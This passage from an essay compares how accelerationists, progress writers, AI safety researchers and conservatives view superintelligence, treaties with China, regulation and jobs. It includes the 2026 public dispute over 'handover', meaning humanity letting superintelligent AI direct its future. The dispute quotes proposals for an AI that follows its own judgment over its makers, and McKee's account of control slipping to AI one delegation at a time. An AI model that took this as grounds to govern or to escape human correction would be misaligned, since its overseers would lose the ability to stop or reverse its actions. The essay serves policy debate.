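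This history affected the field's ideas. Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks included outcomes in which humanity survives but never gets the chance to become posthuman. A religious conservative might consider some of those outcomes a success. In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many lives a civilization spread across the stars could contain. He concluded that someone who wants to maximize total welfare should accept a delay of more than 10 million years in colonizing space if it lowers existential risk by one percentage point. The argument supports extreme caution, but only because so many future lives are at stake. Someone who accepts it would regard a permanent ban on superintelligence as a terrible loss if the ban kept humanity from ever reaching the stars.

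Conservatives have reason to ask what their AI safety allies want after a pause. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to stop the development of superintelligence, and they have suggested that enhancing human intelligence might help people find a safe way forward. Kass and Hawley would object to such enhancement. The joint statement of October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until the public and scientists were ready for it, which leaves open whether people should ever accept it.

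AI safety researchers can reasonably reply that their field's transhumanist roots don't discredit its warnings about risk. Whether a system will escape control depends on how it works, regardless of whether the people worried about it hope to live forever. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became worried after long careers in ordinary computer science. Transhumanists unsurprisingly noticed the problem early, since few others took superintelligence seriously in 2000. The reply is weaker as a defense of the field's goals, because a conservative can accept a transhumanist's evidence about a danger without accepting the same person's plan for avoiding it.

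### Treaties with China

Many AI safety researchers think that only an agreement including China could stop a dangerous race. National conservatives need not reject such an agreement. Their movement's 2022 statement of principles opposes giving the authority of elected governments to transnational bodies, but two governments can make and enforce an agreement themselves without giving up that authority. For example, Ronald Reagan's 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union abolished a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other, and the Senate approved it by 93 to 5.

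AI would be harder to inspect than missiles because software is easy to copy and private companies own most of the chips. In November 2025, researchers at the institute that Yudkowsky founded published a draft treaty that would require anyone with more than a few advanced chips to keep them in monitored facilities. The requirement would apply to American businesses and universities, and many conservatives would find that more intrusive than inspecting a missile base.

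The example also shows a weakness in Miller's hope that fear of extinction would hold a treaty together. If researchers solved alignment, that fear would disappear and each government would be more tempted to build first. A government might still prefer a treaty because it could lose the race. Suppose it has a chance *q* of winning, would gain *W* if it won and would lose *D* if its rival did, both compared with a treaty that everyone observes. It should prefer the treaty when

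(1 − q) × D > q × W

If the United States and China are equally likely to win, a nationalist should want the treaty if he thinks Chinese dominance would be worse than American dominance would be good. If the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, he should want it only if losing would be more than four times as bad as winning would be good. American confidence therefore makes an agreement less attractive to the United States, while China's lower chance of winning gives it more reason to want one.

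### Trust in regulators

Accelerationists expect regulators to be slow, ignorant or captured by large companies. Progress writers share some of these worries but usually want a more capable agency. AI safety researchers tend to want technical experts who can test models. Conservatives are divided. *Before Leviathan Wakes* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes an "irreconcilable tension between libertarianism and conservatism" in its author's thinking, and attributes it to many other reflective people on the right.

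Conservative lawyers spent decades trying to limit federal agencies, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A regulator of frontier AI would have to apply general terms such as "unreasonable risk" to systems Congress had not foreseen, and companies could challenge each decision in court. Conservatives who want such a regulator would have to write a detailed law or accept some of the agency discretion they have opposed.

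The groups also want to hold companies accountable in different ways. Gage notes that AI safety groups use "accountability" to mean evaluations of models, while AI populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas. Many national conservatives are closer to the populists here, since they ask who has power before they ask how a system behaves.

McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, defines control in a way that could apply to a company or an agency. A person has control if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did, and if they have something to lose by failing to act. In the example, only the makers can stop the superintelligence, and they might lose little by letting it continue. McKee wants a named person responsible for every consequential decision, a supervisor with authority to stop the system, and published figures comparing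 how long companies take to build AI with how long they take to check it. A conservative who distrusts expert agencies could support much of this, because it makes particular people answerable without giving officials wide discretion.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In the autumn of 2026, people in the industry began to argue in public about something close to the example, which they called "handover," meaning that humanity survives but lets AI direct its future. In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball attacked a "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace people as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported that he hoped people would become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded." He noted that believers in the consensus would have expected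 far more unemployment by now. That is evidence about how fast AI displaces people, but not about where the process ends, and Ball admitted that he could be wrong. He later published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on OpenAI's website as his personal view.

Some people defend handover. Teslo quotes Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in AI safety, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. He suggested telling it, "please arrange the world as you see fit." Unlike the AI in the worked example, Alexander's would follow its own judgment instead of its makers' orders. This would be safer if the company that made it were selfish, but more dangerous if people had misjudged the AI's values.

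On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited Amodei's remark that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta had rejected a "handover" of society, and Altman had said people should have agency over the future. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, cited Genesis that week to argue that God gave dominion over the earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents."

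Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei distinguished AI that governs people from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes even if giving it control would be more efficient. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products.

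Amodei's distinction accounts for most of the remarks that Mills cited. The hardest to fit comes from a 2024 essay, in which he imagined AI systems distributing economic resources according to what they thought made sense to reward. That is closer to governing, though he presented it as only one possible future. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI safety, found Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) disagreed, citing Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

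Nobody knows how common support for handover is. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community favors it. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay, so her figure is better read as an informed impression than a measurement. Ball told Axios that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles but that many who hold it don't think it is good, so people who predict handover are easily confused with people who want it.

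A society could also keep to Amodei's distinction and still lose control. McKee argues that organizations hand control to AI "one delegation at a time," so AI does not have to seize it. A welfare office might let AI draft its decisions, then let it decide the cases that nobody appeals. After some years, no official would know enough to overrule it, even though nobody had voted to let AI govern. Amodei recognizes one version of this danger, since he wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps build the next generation of AI.

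Executives who want to keep building AI have used language that Hawley could have used, so the dispute does not divide neatly between accelerationists and conservatives. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on November 30, calls it imperative to build smarter AI but also supports limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." Somebody would have to set that limit and enforce it on every competitor. Boaz Barak, a researcher who also wants people to stay in control, thinks a cap on the rate of progress is necessary but, according to Mowshowitz, does not know a good way to set one. Apart from not building superintelligence, Mowshowitz knows of no plan that avoids handing control to AI without being at least as bad. Miller and other conservatives who want a ban reached the same conclusion without sharing most of his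 assumptions.

### What each side has trouble answering

Accelerationists rely on markets to make companies serve people. In the example, however, most people have no labor to bargain with, and customers whose income comes from the company have little power over it. Market discipline protects people less as AI gets better at doing all work. Accelerationists can answer that competition among many owners would prevent this, but then they need a reason to think no single company will get far ahead.

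Progress writers want AI that is capable enough to cure diseases but does not make people unnecessary. The same general abilities may do both, and nobody has shown how to get the first result without the second. Ball acknowledged part of this problem when he said that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies outcompeted human ones.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), himself a critic of the AI race, makes the most serious charge against AI safety. He considers a plan that Alexander wants to keep available, in which the more responsible companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it only just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as openly seeking dominance, because both plans assume that "we" are the good guys and should get there first.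 A defender can reply that motives matter, since a careful company would spend its lead on safety, but outsiders have to take those motives on trust. The charge does not apply to Yudkowsky, who wants everyone to stop, but a lasting ban would require close monitoring of computers around the world, possibly for decades.

Conservatives have to explain to the parents of a dying child why dignity justifies giving up a cure that superintelligence could find. They can answer that specialized medical AI might find it instead, which may be true for many diseases. If it is false for some, they need to say how many deaths they would accept to preserve meaningful work and self-government. They also have to consider that most people who write about the dignity of work have interesting jobs, and that many others might gladly give up a tedious job for a comfortable life.

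The table below gives each group's usual view. "Inferred" marks an entry that extends the group's stated reasoning to a subject it has discussed less.

| Subject | Accelerationists | Progress writers | AI safety researchers | Religious and national conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | Mostly a scare story that slows useful technology | A real problem that research and testing can reduce | The main reason to slow down or stop | One danger among several, though Miller puts it first |
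| Jobs | Technology creates more work than it removes | Growth is worth some disruption if people get help adapting (inferred) | Less urgent than loss of control, but people without work may lose influence | A central concern, because work gives people purpose and independence |
| Enhancement | Welcome; Verdon would go beyond the human form | Acceptable if it is safe and people choose it (inferred) | No common view; several founders favor it | Mostly opposed when it goes beyond healing, though pronatalists often disagree |
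| Company power | Competition limits it, and governments are more dangerous | Acceptable with security rules and outside testing | Dangerous if a superintelligence obeys only a few people | A central concern, especially when companies overrule parents, towns or the nation |
| Children | AI tutors will improve education | AI tutors are promising, and narrow safety rules are reasonable (inferred) | Seldom the main subject, but many support protections | Keep companion chatbots away from minors and protect parents' authority |
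| Pace | As fast as possible | Fast, with conditions on dangerous abilities | Anything from slower, tested development to a complete halt | Slower, and some would never build superintelligence |
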